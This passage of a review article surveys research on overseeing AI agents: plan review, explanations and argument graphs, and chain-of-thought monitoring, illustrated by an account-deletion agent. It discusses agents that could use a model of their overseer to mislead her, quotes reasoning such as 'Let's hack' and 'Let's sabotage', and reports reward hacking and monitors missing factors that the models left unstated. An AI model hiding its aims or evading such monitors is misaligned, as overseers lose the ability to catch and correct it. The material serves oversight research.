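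Persiani and Hellström, in *The Mirror Agent Model*, measured the cost of legible behaviour in a simulation. An agent moved through tunnels with obstacles and patches of several colours, and its goal was to walk on one colour as much as possible. They changed the score the agent gave to each action:

legible score = ordinary score + α log P(true goal | action, state)

The added term is larger when the action makes the agent's true goal seem more likely to an observer, and α sets the weight of this term. As α rose from 0 to 5, the agent increasingly avoided the other colours, and the researchers' measure of legibility rose from 0.30 to 0.51. Its chance of getting through a tunnel without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. At α = 1, legibility had already reached 0.48, while the success rate had fallen only to 95%.

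The order in which an agent describes its plan can also help people recognize its goal. In a user study, Persiani and Hellström had a robot announce its planned actions in the usual order, in reverse, or with the most informative first. Participants guessed the robot's goal much sooner when the most informative actions came first. On average, these were the actions that directly brought about part of the goal. By this rule, our agent should mention the deletion before the export.

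Both techniques give the agent a reason to keep an estimate of what its overseer believes, which it could also use to mislead her. Sreedharan and colleagues' book includes methods for hiding goals and for lying. So when an agent chooses a plan because it looks normal, that appearance is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

### Plan review in current agents

Language-model agents seldom have a formal model to reconcile, so their designers mostly let people read and edit the plan, which is written in prose. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a Microsoft research prototype that adapts the Magentic-One team of agents to work with a user. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. A plan to collect recent research papers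 in a spreadsheet, for instance, has a web-browsing agent find the papers and a coding agent create the file. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in a chat, or request a new plan, and work starts only when she presses "Accept".

Magentic-UI has a separate safeguard for individual actions. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For a possibly irreversible action, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether approval is needed.

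Mozannar and colleagues tested the system with another language model playing the user, on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web browsing and work with files. When the simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each task, the completion rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. This is evidence that an agent can make good use of help, but it is unknown how much of the gain came from plan review, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks and assisted when the agent got stuck.

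Twelve people also tried the system. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, and some found this easier than writing a plan themselves. Others complained that the plans were wordy and packed several ideas into one step, or that the agent ignored their changes.

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the plan modes of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In these modes, the agent explores the existing code and then drafts a plan listing which files it will change and how. The developer can revise the draft before the agent starts editing.

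Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use such plans. Six skimmed them, limited their reading time or moved straight on. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. Checking the code later instead is reasonable when mistakes can be undone, but it would not restore deleted accounts. One practitioner kept pressing Enter at confirmation prompts out of habit.

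### Whether taking part gives people well-founded trust

Working on a plan might make people more alert to its faults. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than those in use today. Each person used the assistant for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm or planning a trip. Half of the participants could add, delete, edit and split the steps of the plan, while the rest had to use it unchanged. Half of each group could also approve or correct each action as the assistant worked, which made four groups of about 60 people.

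In the study by He and colleagues, three of the six initial plans were sound and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated when they trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating.

Calibrated trust in the plans averaged 50 or 51% in all four groups, so editing made no difference overall. We calculate from the figures for each task that people who could not edit trusted about 87% of both the sound plans and the flawed ones, so their trust hardly depended on whether a plan was sound (d′ of roughly zero). He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were well organised and covered most of the request.

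People's edits helped with one flawed plan and harmed several good ones. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into a single step, although the assistant could perform only one action per step. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, compared with 10 to 13% of people who could edit it. In the alarm task, for example, the original plan was correct, and editing lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% among people who left the execution to the assistant. Taking part in planning also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and made people less confident in the plans.

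A weakness of the trust measure is that a plan's rating did not always predict the outcome. The credit card plan was rated as flawed, yet the assistant completed that task correctly 78% of the time on its own. The trip plan had the top rating, but the assistant usually chose the wrong itinerary and succeeded only 6% of the time. Letting people correct individual actions raised that to about 23%. The measure therefore classified some sensible trust as misplaced and some unwise trust as calibrated.

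Across the study, the assistant failed in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a top-rated plan. In most of these failures, it filled in the wrong details for an action or produced no usable action. Current agents should make far fewer such errors, but there is less reason to think people have become better at spotting a flaw in a well-written plan.

### A more detailed plan for coding agents

Felder and colleagues built a system called Waypoint to make plan review more useful. Its plans separate the agent's assumptions from its decisions. They show whether each assumption is based on evidence in the code, an outside source, a check the agent will run later, or nothing. They also list what the agent could not inspect, the alternatives it rejected, and tests for each phase of the work. The reviewer can comment on any part, and the agent then revises the plan.

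Sixteen participants, mostly developers, each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
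| Corrections or additions to the software's behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Feeling of control (out of 5) | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Reviewers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Participants asked for more substantial changes with Waypoint, and more of those changes reached the finished code. The improved format may not be the only reason, since Waypoint also instructed the agent to work through the tests and record evidence for each.

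Participants were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they scored about the same on a quiz about the code and the plan. With 16 people and three questions, the quiz could have missed a real gain in understanding. The experiment also did not include plans with known errors, so it cannot show whether Waypoint helps people reject bad ones. The tests of the finished software cannot show this either, because all 32 implementations passed, as did 16 that the agents wrote without any plan.

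### What approval leaves open

A reader can question only the assumptions she notices in a plan. One of Felder's interviewees described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow. The agent had not found the rule, which was buried in another team's wiki. In the Magentic-UI study, the agent assumed that the user did not live in Washington state when it looked up aquarium prices. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that such assumptions also cause problems when people review finished work.

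In the deletion plan, the step "identify inactive accounts" relies on the 12-month rule without stating it. Waypoint has the agent reread its draft for premises it used but did not state, which might reveal the rule. The workflow in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) requires the agent to look for ambiguities before planning and ask about any that would have serious consequences. Both methods depend on the agent recognising that it has made a choice. For the choices it misses, the overseer still needs to see each account's billing status.

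Short plans also leave many decisions for later. The median Magentic-UI plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks its developers used, and each step could involve many actions. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the value of a displayed plan depends on whether it captures what the agent will do after tool results change its situation.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely coding agents follow a plan, using 21,120 runs with four older models. The agents received a plan to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Nothing forced them to follow it, and they often skipped or reordered phases. This standard plan helped them fix more bugs, and a reminder every five steps made them follow it more closely. A poor plan was worse than none, so careless edits by an overseer could hurt an agent's performance.

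Liu and colleagues score compliance as the geometric mean of three fractions:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. POC is the share that first occurred in the right relative order. PPF falls below 1 when the agent adds phases that were not in the plan. Software can calculate all three from the trace, even for a prose plan, once it has matched each action to a phase.

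An agent can get a high compliance score even when its deviations from the plan do harm. Suppose the approved plan is to select the accounts, export the invoices, delete the accounts and load the file, but the agent deletes the accounts before exporting, so every invoice is lost. PPC is 1 because all four phases occur, PPF is 1 because the agent adds nothing, and POC is 0.75 because three of the four phases are in the right relative order. The compliance score is still 0.91.

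Some departures from a plan are improvements, and an agent that asked about every one would be tiresome to supervise. Magentic-UI's Orchestrator asks for the user's approval whenever it decides to replan, which some participants found excessive when they had requested the change themselves. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change. Under that rule, the deletion agent could retry a failed export on its own, but it would have to ask again if its list grew from 400 accounts to 4,000.

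## Showing the reasons for an action as an argument

When an overseer doubts a step in a plan, some agents can explain why they chose it from a log of the beliefs and goals they acted on. Others can lay out the reasons for and against an action as a graph, and a program then works out which reasons hold up against the objections. Both techniques come from symbolic AI, and researchers have recently begun using language models to write the graphs.

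### Answering "why?" from the log

Suppose the account-deletion agent had the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which stores beliefs, goals and plans as separate symbolic items. Its goal is to clear out inactive accounts, and it has two plans for an account with no login for 12 months. It can move the account to an archive if the archive has room, or it can delete the account. The overseer asks why it deleted account 4071 at step 9.

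Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX* (2026), describe a program that answers such questions for agents written in Jason, a BDI programming language. As the agent runs, a separate explainer stores what it did, what it believed and which plans it had adopted, with a time stamp for each step. When a question arrives, the explainer first checks that the log contains the deletion at step 9. If it does not, the answer is simply that the agent did no such thing. Otherwise the explainer collects every factor that fits one of its rules:

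| Factor | What the explainer looks up | Answer for account 4071 |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | The goals whose plans led to the action | The agent wanted to clear out inactive accounts |
| Belief | The conditions of the chosen plan and of the action | It believed that nobody had logged in for 12 months |
| Belief about an alternative | The condition that ruled out another plan for the same goal | It believed that the archive was full |
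| Preference | Another plan that was possible but ranked lower | None here, but with room in the archive it might be "deleting is better than archiving" |

The explainer leaves out any condition that an earlier step guaranteed. If the agent had just exported the invoices, for example, the answer would not mention that the invoice file exists.

The time stamps matter because an agent may repeat an action for different reasons. Winikoff and colleagues' example is a cleaning robot that checks one location after another. When someone asks why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the explainer returns eight factors, including the beliefs that there was garbage at that location at time 2 and none at time 1, and five goals with names like "ensure_pick_rec". The answer is accurate but mostly useful to the person who wrote the program.

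Jason runs the first listed plan whose condition holds, so an apparent preference for archiving might only reflect the order in which someone typed the plans. The explainer therefore reports preferences only when the programmer has supplied them separately. It does not trace complicated chains of inference. In the demonstration, Winikoff and colleagues translated the robot's log by hand, and they did not test the answers on users.

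### Finding the point of disagreement

Even a complete answer about account 4071 leaves out yearly fees, because the agent had no belief about them. In a conversation, the overseer can bring them up by saying what she expected to happen.

*Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) presents a dialogue between two sides, each with its own version of the run. One side asks why an action did or did not take place. The other names the plan behind the action, then the beliefs that triggered the plan, then the observation or earlier plan that produced each belief. Either side can accept a statement, question it or assert something different.

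In one example, a rover stops at a waypoint instead of going on to collect a sample. The questioner asks why it did not move, and the rover's side asks why it should have. The questioner names a plan with three conditions: the rover was at the waypoint, it had the goal of reaching the sample, and the terrain was safe. They agree on the first two, but the rover had observed at time 15 that the terrain was no longer safe.

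Dennis and Oren proved that every such dialogue ends, since the questions keep moving to earlier points in a finite run. They also proved that when two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will reach a difference in their plans, priorities or observations. However, the "human" in their examples was a second program, and they chose compact dialogues from many less focused ones. They suggest asking only about points on which the two sides differ. The proofs also assume that neither side forgets a belief or misapplies a rule, an assumption that people may not meet.

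With this method, the overseer could ask why the agent deleted account 4071 and learn that it was following the 12-month plan. She could reply that she had expected a plan to keep the account of any customer who has paid for the year. The agent would answer that its library contains no such plan, and she would know that the missing plan was the mistake.

It would be better to find the missing rule before the deletion. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that inspectors ask about actions the agent ought to refuse. In their example, an inspector asks a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store why it can't go to a certain waypoint. The rover tests the instruction internally, without moving, and reports that the waypoint is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow. The company could ask the deletion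 agent, "Why can't you delete a customer who has paid for this year?" The agent would find nothing to stop the deletion, which would show that no rule protects those customers. Luckcuck and colleagues had designed the question feature but not yet built it.

### Why this and not that

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive answer explains why the agent didn't choose that alternative and leaves out factors irrelevant to the comparison. A planner may have to work out a second plan to give such an answer, but a BDI explainer can filter the factors it already has.

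*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) illustrates the filter with an agent that wants coffee. It can use a staff kitchen, a colleague's coffee machine or a shop. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six factors, including that the colleague, Ann, was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why it got its own card instead of someone else's, only two of the six remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

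To explain why an agent chose one action over another, the explainer drops every goal that both actions would have served, along with the conditions of earlier steps. It keeps the factors from the point where the two options diverged. Winikoff tested this on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Beyond ten factors, full answers could keep growing while the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length.

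He then tested both kinds of answer in a survey, analysing 104 of the 161 responses after removing participants who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none.

Participants trusted both machines more when given contrastive explanations than when given full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. In two of the six scenarios, they were also more confident that the machine had acted correctly. They rated their own understanding higher in only one scenario, and a result of that strength could easily occur by chance across six tests.

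Neither kind of explanation reliably increased trust compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put them off.

A contrastive explanation can also leave out the most important reason. In one scenario, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The full explanation mentions that the first side is ready. The contrastive explanation is only "I did this because I have a spatula," because the software had compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake. Participants preferred the full explanation here, although they preferred the contrastive one in the first two scenarios. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

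The study did not test whether either kind of explanation helps an overseer catch errors. Winikoff treats both machines as trustworthy, so participants had no bad decisions to refuse, and he measured understanding by asking them how well they understood.

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) tested three styles of explanation on 21 specialists in underwater vehicles. The styles differed in how many reasons they gave for manoeuvres such as spiralling upwards, and in how much detail. Participants rated their understanding highest when the system listed several possible reasons in few words. Trust scores were highest when it gave several reasons in detail, but the difference in trust was not statistically significant. The study was small, with seven people per style. The explanations also came from an expert who had commented on videos of missions, so they might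 not match what the vehicle's software did.

### Working out which arguments stand

A BDI log lists the reasons that led to an action but doesn't show how well they stand up to objections. For that, researchers use abstract argumentation frameworks, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. A framework is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. It is "abstract" because the procedure for evaluating the arguments uses only the attacks between them and ignores their content.

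Imagine that the deletion agent has learned about the yearly fees. It presents three arguments:

- A: Unused accounts may be deleted.
- B: Some of these customers pay yearly fees. (B attacks A.)
- C: The company has refunded those fees. (C attacks B.)

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, set out the standard procedure for finding the accepted arguments. A set of arguments S defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, something in S attacks the attacker. An argument with no attackers needs no defence. Let Γ(S) be all the arguments that S defends. The procedure starts with the empty set and applies Γ repeatedly:

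E₀ = ∅, E₁ = Γ(E₀), E₂ = Γ(E₁), and so on until the set stops changing.

For the deletion case this gives:

1. E₁ = {C}. Nothing attacks C, so the procedure accepts it.
2. E₂ = {A, C}. The only attacker of A is B, and C attacks B, so the set now defends A.
3. E₃ = {A, C}. B stays out because nothing attacks C, and the procedure stops.

The result, called the grounded extension, contains A, so the deletion may go ahead. Without C, nothing would attack B, so the accepted set would be {B} and A would fail. The overseer should therefore check C by looking in the payment records to see whether the company really refunded the fees.

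If she finds that it did not, she can add argument D, "The refunds never reached the customers' banks," which attacks C. The procedure then accepts D and B and rejects A, so she has overturned the decision without reading any of the agent's code.

Suppose instead that one record shows the refunds and another shows that they failed, so C and D attack each other. Every argument then has an attacker, so nothing can be accepted at the first step and the accepted set is empty. The agent has no accepted case for deletion until someone settles which record is right. This caution is appropriate for actions that can't be undone.

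However, the procedure cannot find missing arguments. In the original deletion case, the agent never thought of yearly fees, so its graph would contain only A, and A would pass.

### Plans that come with a defence

Between 2012 and 2016, the University of Aberdeen ran a project called Scrutable Autonomous Systems, which aimed to let people question plans that several agents had made together. The arguments the agents made while planning would become the record. In the project's example, one agent suggests an action because it is cheap. Another objects that the action does not address safety concerns and proposes a different one, and no agent objects to that. A user who wants to know more about the safety concerns can ask for the guideline behind the objection.

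*Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation* (Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues, 2014) demonstrates the idea with a drone that takes photographs and normally returns to base. This time it announces that it will fly to airfield B. When the operator asks about the alternatives, it answers that it rejected the base because a malfunction means it has to land immediately, and airfield A because visibility there is too low for a visual landing. The operator then asks about an automated landing at A, and the drone replies that it has detected no instrument landing equipment there.

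An operator who knows that airfield A has such equipment could see that the drone's information is out of date. Caminada and colleagues wanted operators to be able to add facts like this and have the system plan again. A program builds arguments from rules such as "low visibility at A rules out a visual landing at A" and uses the accepted ones to choose where to fly, so the explanation and the decision come from the same arguments.

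The drawback is that people have to write the rules. The operator also had to type questions using the system's own symbols, such as "alpA" for an automated landing at airfield A. The demonstration did not include a user test.

### Argument graphs from language models

Language models can write arguments about almost any subject, which removes the need for hand-written rules. One way researchers use them to build graphs is to convert existing text. *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2025) reports a score of 94.44 out of 100 on a standard collection of annotated essays, 5.7 points above earlier work, and 0.81 out of 1 for identifying how arguments relate to one another in a collection of short texts. The pipeline in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) also rebuilds arguments from ordinary prose. Good scores on such tasks mean that the graph matches the text,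 but the text may still not give the agent's real reasons.

The other way is to compute the decision from the graph. In *ArgLLM-App* (2026), a language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a fixed formula computes the verdict. Users can change the graph, and the system then recalculates the verdict. Unlike in Dung's graphs, arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each argument has a starting strength between 0 and 1.

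One common formula for combining the strengths is called DF-QuAD. For an argument with a single attacker and no supporters, it reduces to:

final strength = starting strength × (1 − attacker's final strength)

Suppose the model gives A a starting strength of 0.8, B 0.9 and C 0.7. Nothing attacks C, so it stays at 0.7. B falls to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and A ends at 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.58. If the agent acts on any argument that reaches 0.5, it deletes the accounts. If the model had given C 0.5 instead, A would have ended at 0.44 and the agent would have kept the accounts. The overseer can check whether the company refunded the fees, but she has no obvious way to check whether C's strength should be 0.7 or 0.5. The simpler accepted-or-rejected graph is easier to oversee in this respect.

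Han and colleagues compared several of these methods with a model that answers directly. They used six collections of debates, and the task was to judge an outcome, such as which side won or whether a reply changed someone's mind.

| Method | Accuracy on debates |
|---|---|
| Existing argument-graph method (ArgLLM) | 64.6–65.7% |
| Language model answering directly | 74.4% |
| Best direct method, a model that scores set answers | 77.0% |
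| Han and colleagues' method (Qnt-Arg) | 78.4% |

The existing method made the decision easier to inspect but lowered accuracy by almost nine percentage points. The new method recovered the loss by writing arguments from the viewpoints of the actual speakers. It also set the claim's starting strength to another model's direct judgement of the answer, and accuracy fell when the researchers replaced that judgement with a neutral 0.5. So part of the improvement comes from a starting value that the arguments in the graph don't explain.

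Han and colleagues built a second method for checking facts against retrieved documents. When two documents contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other, and the grounded procedure selects which documents to accept. When the system filtered out the rejected documents, a language model did better in all six settings than one that used the retrieved documents alone. But the language model still gives the final answer, and may base it on something other than the accepted documents.

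*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents ArgEval, a system that builds reusable graphs from policy documents. A company could use such a graph to hold its rules for deleting accounts. If a manager added "pays yearly" as a reason against deletion, the change would protect those customers in every later decision. In tests with one model, ArgEval needed between 1 and 5 million input tokens, compared with 17 million for the model alone. Its score for ranking the options ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 depending on the settings, against 0.96 for the model alone, so a poor choice of settings could make the recommendations noticeably worse.

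In *ARGORA* (2026), several models act as experts and build one graph together. The system then removes individual links and recomputes the result to find which links the decision depends on, which automates what we did by hand when we removed C. The paper leaves tests with people for future work.

### Whether people judge better with a graph

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs with text in a study of 204 people. A language model built an argument map for each verbal or visual reasoning question, and the system presented the map as either an interactive graph or prose. The researchers measured how well people's trust in the answers matched whether the answers were right.

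On verbal questions, people's trust was better calibrated with graphs than with text, especially on harder questions and among more analytical participants. However, people found the graphs more demanding and less satisfying. On visual questions, graphs made calibration worse, but people found them more engaging and helpful.

Most arguments about deleting accounts are verbal, so a graph might help, but it would need to be small. In an earlier design study with ten participants, people complained that boxes full of sentences were no easier than ordinary text. One suggested a limit of three or four layers, with three to five boxes in each.

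### When the argument is not the cause

A language-model agent might decide to delete the accounts for one reason and then write a graph that gives another. The graph would then be unfaithful even if the calculation over it were correct. Researchers have found ways to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answers, and an agent's designers can prevent some of the problem by making the action depend on the graph.

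In the deletion case, the harness would block the deletion unless the procedure accepted A. The graph would then be a real cause of the action, as in the Aberdeen drone. The model's reasons for proposing C would remain hidden, but showing that C was false would stop the deletion. This is a strong safeguard as long as the agent has no other way to delete accounts and someone raises the right objections.

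In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) accept that an explanation written after the fact may not match the agent's real decision process, but argue that it can still be useful if it helps people predict what the agent will do. They record an agent's behaviour, train a decision tree to imitate it, and take the branch of the tree that leads to a given action. A language model then puts the conditions on that branch into words.

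Tests of the method used simulated rescue agents, one to clear rubble and one to treat victims. Some agents explored every room before they rescued anyone. When an action fitted both exploring and rescuing, GPT-4 on its own assumed that the agent was rescuing, and it named the exploring agents' strategy correctly in none of 20 such cases. When it was also given the branch of the tree, it was right in 90%. A model without a record of the agent's strategy may therefore describe what it expects a sensible agent to do.

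In a study with 29 participants, these explanations helped people predict the agent's next action. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as without an explanation, and about 14 times as high as with explanations written from raw observations, which suggests that the latter were worse than none. Prediction is a useful test for routine supervision, but it is weaker evidence for rare cases, where the imitation may act differently from the agent.

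### When the facts are invented

Language models sometimes state false information as fact, and C could be such an invention. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations. Their marks had no statistically significant relation to what the model had invented. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much as the accurate one, or more, because it could have been true of another agent.

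The researchers concluded that people cannot reliably detect invented facts. That may be right, but the standard error they report is so large that their data are consistent with anything from no ability to a strong one. The participants were also university students judging an unfamiliar simulation. An account manager might recognise a false statement about refunds, though it would be unwise to depend on that.

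A graph makes facts easier to check because it shows each one separately. *GroundWork* (2026) links every part of an argument to its source, so a reader can see where a claim came from. Cakar and Kristensson add verified facts to the graph as separate arguments, which attack any claim that contradicts them. If the payment system showed no refunds, that record would automatically attack C, and A would fail before the overseer saw the proposal.

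Such checks work only for claims that a trusted record covers. A payment system can show whether the company issued refunds, but not whether a customer is likely to come back.

### When explanations persuade without informing

An explanation that contains no false statements can still mislead by what it leaves out. The danger grows if developers train models on how convincing people find their explanations. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks in Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control* whether people could tell good actions from bad ones if they had only explanations that AI systems had made as compelling as possible, without regard for honesty.

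He compares the overseer to a consumer who takes advice from finance experts. The experts know far more than she does, and they care about neither her nor the truth. She can control only what she rewards them for. One of his suggestions is to ask one expert for a recommendation and a second to argue against it, then reward whichever is more persuasive. The first expert then has a reason to avoid claims that the second could expose.

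For the deletion agent, a second model would look for reasons to keep the accounts. It might find the yearly fees and add B to the graph, which the first model had no incentive to do. A graph suits this arrangement because the overseer can see which objections are unanswered. But if both models overlook the fees, the graph will contain only A. The overseer may also pick the wrong winner when the dispute depends on knowledge she lacks. Christiano notes that AI systems may reason in ways far less familiar to us than human experts do, so success with human experts would not guarantee success with AI.

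He proposed testing such arrangements by having human experts argue before a judge who doesn't know the subject, then comparing the judge's answers with the ones the experts would have given. The studies by Winikoff and by Wang and colleagues show why such a test has to score the judge's decisions. Winikoff found that shorter explanations increased trust, with little sign that people understood more. Wang and colleagues found that people preferred the format that made their judgement worse. A developer who trained a model on ratings of trust or preference could end up with explanations that people like and trust but that leave them less able to refuse a bad proposal.

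## Reading the reasoning that language models write

An argument graph that a language model writes to justify a decision is meant for a reader. A chain of thought also helps the model do the work. Developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought, which can run to tens of thousands of words, and the models solve harder problems with one than without. The account-deletion agent's chain of thought might include the line "The user didn't define inactive, so I'll use 12 months without a login."

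The text can also contain intentions that a model would leave out of its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives examples such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which developers typically reward a correct final result and ignore how the reasoning before it looks. Training therefore puts less pressure on a model to keep improper aims out of its chain of thought than out of its answers.

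Few people could read all this text, so most of its readers are automated monitors. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside testers and governments already use AI models to monitor other AI models. The text's value to a person or a monitor depends on whether it includes the relevant reasoning.

### Working memory and habit

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model makes one pass through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it at the start of the next pass.

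A model therefore has to use the text when a calculation is too long for one pass. Suppose it can carry out ten successive steps in one pass, and a problem needs forty, each of which depends on the one before. The model then has to write down at least three intermediate results. On such tasks the chain of thought is its working memory, and Korbak and colleagues call the need to write it a "necessity to think out loud". On easier tasks the model could answer at once but often writes out its reasoning anyway, which they call a "propensity".

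An overseer has reason to expect relevant content in a chain of thought only when the model must write out intermediate results to complete the task. On an easy task, the model may write out its reasoning only from habit, and that habit may weaken if, for example, developers penalise long texts or the model learns that someone is monitoring its reasoning. A harmless-looking chain of thought on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the model has no harmful aim, although a harmful-looking one is still worth investigating.

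When a model has to write out its reasoning, the text must carry information the model can use, but people might not understand it. Korbak and colleagues think they usually will, because models first learn language from human writing and tend to keep using words in the ordinary way. A model also has to write out its reasoning only when that reasoning takes many steps. An agent can delete the wrong accounts with a single query, without needing any working memory. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning, but they think it likely for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage.

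### How researchers measure it

A chain of thought that is not fully faithful can still be monitorable, meaning that a reader can use it to detect something specific. If a model writes "Let's hack", that phrase is enough for a monitor to detect the hack, even if the rest of the text is a poor guide to the model's computation. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence.

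One way to test a chain of thought is to change something in the input and see whether the text mentions its influence. Suppose the company suspects that its agent is more likely to delete customers who have complained. It runs the agent many times on the same account, with and without a complaint on file. Let p₁ be the share of runs that end in deletion when the complaint is there, and p₀ the share when it is not. If p₁ is the larger, then at least this fraction of the deletions in the first group must owe something to the complaint:

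R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Now let a be the fraction of those deletions in which the reasoning gives the complaint as an influence. The monitorability score is

M = min(1, a / R)

If the agent deletes the account in 60% of runs with the complaint and 45% without it, R is (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60, or 25%. If the text gives the complaint as a reason in only 5% of the deletions, M is 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.2. An M below 1 means the text mentions the influence less often than the influence must have occurred.

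This score comes from OpenAI's work, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind it. The score describes a whole set of runs and cannot identify which deletions the complaint caused. A model could also get a perfect score by naming every fact in the file as an influence.

In another test, researchers collect runs in which an agent did or did not misbehave, show one monitor only the actions and another the actions and the chain of thought, and measure how much more misbehaviour the second monitor catches. This is closer to what an overseer wants to know, but the researchers must know which runs were bad. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that they often have to use rules of thumb for this, and that the resulting labelling errors make the estimates less reliable.

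Researchers can also edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. If it never does, the model probably didn't use that text to reach its answer.

### From hints to hard diagnoses

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of the first kind in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

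Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied in the same year that such tests were too easy. A model can use a hint without writing anything, so its text may be a justification written after it chose an answer. In their experiments, the models needed the chain of thought to do the task, and monitors detected almost everything they were meant to detect. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI also found that monitors reading the reasoning were highly reliable at catching reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a coding task by exploiting a flaw in the test.

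OpenAI then built a larger set of evaluations, which Guan, Wang and colleagues described in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). In some, a monitor had to work out what had influenced an answer. In others, it had to identify which steps the model had taken, or whether the result had some property, such as cheating. Most models were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not noticeably reduced monitorability. But Bürger and colleagues note that the OpenAI researchers did not measure whether the models had needed the written reasoning.

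Bürger and colleagues did measure this, and they found failures even when the text was necessary. They split necessity into levels, which the deletion agent can illustrate:

| Level | What the text is needed for | In the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The agent could choose correctly at once |
| 1 | Reaching the decision | The agent must add up payments in writing, but a complaint could tip the decision at the very end |
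| 2 | Processing the factor that the monitor is looking for | The complaint affects how the agent does the written work, so it cannot be added separately at the end |
| 3 | A stretch of consecutive steps devoted mainly to that factor | The agent has to work out at length how to get rid of people who complain |

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One task was to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, with ten possible answers. The researchers removed one fact at a time, sampled about a thousand chains of thought in each experimental condition, and had another language model judge whether each chain used the fact as a reason. They counted the chain of thought as necessary only where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it.

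In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field about the hormone thyroxine in the patient's record influenced at least 24%. The texts almost never gave either as a reason. On a second medical task, with 48 possible diagnoses, the model also mentioned the influence of age and sex less often than it should have.

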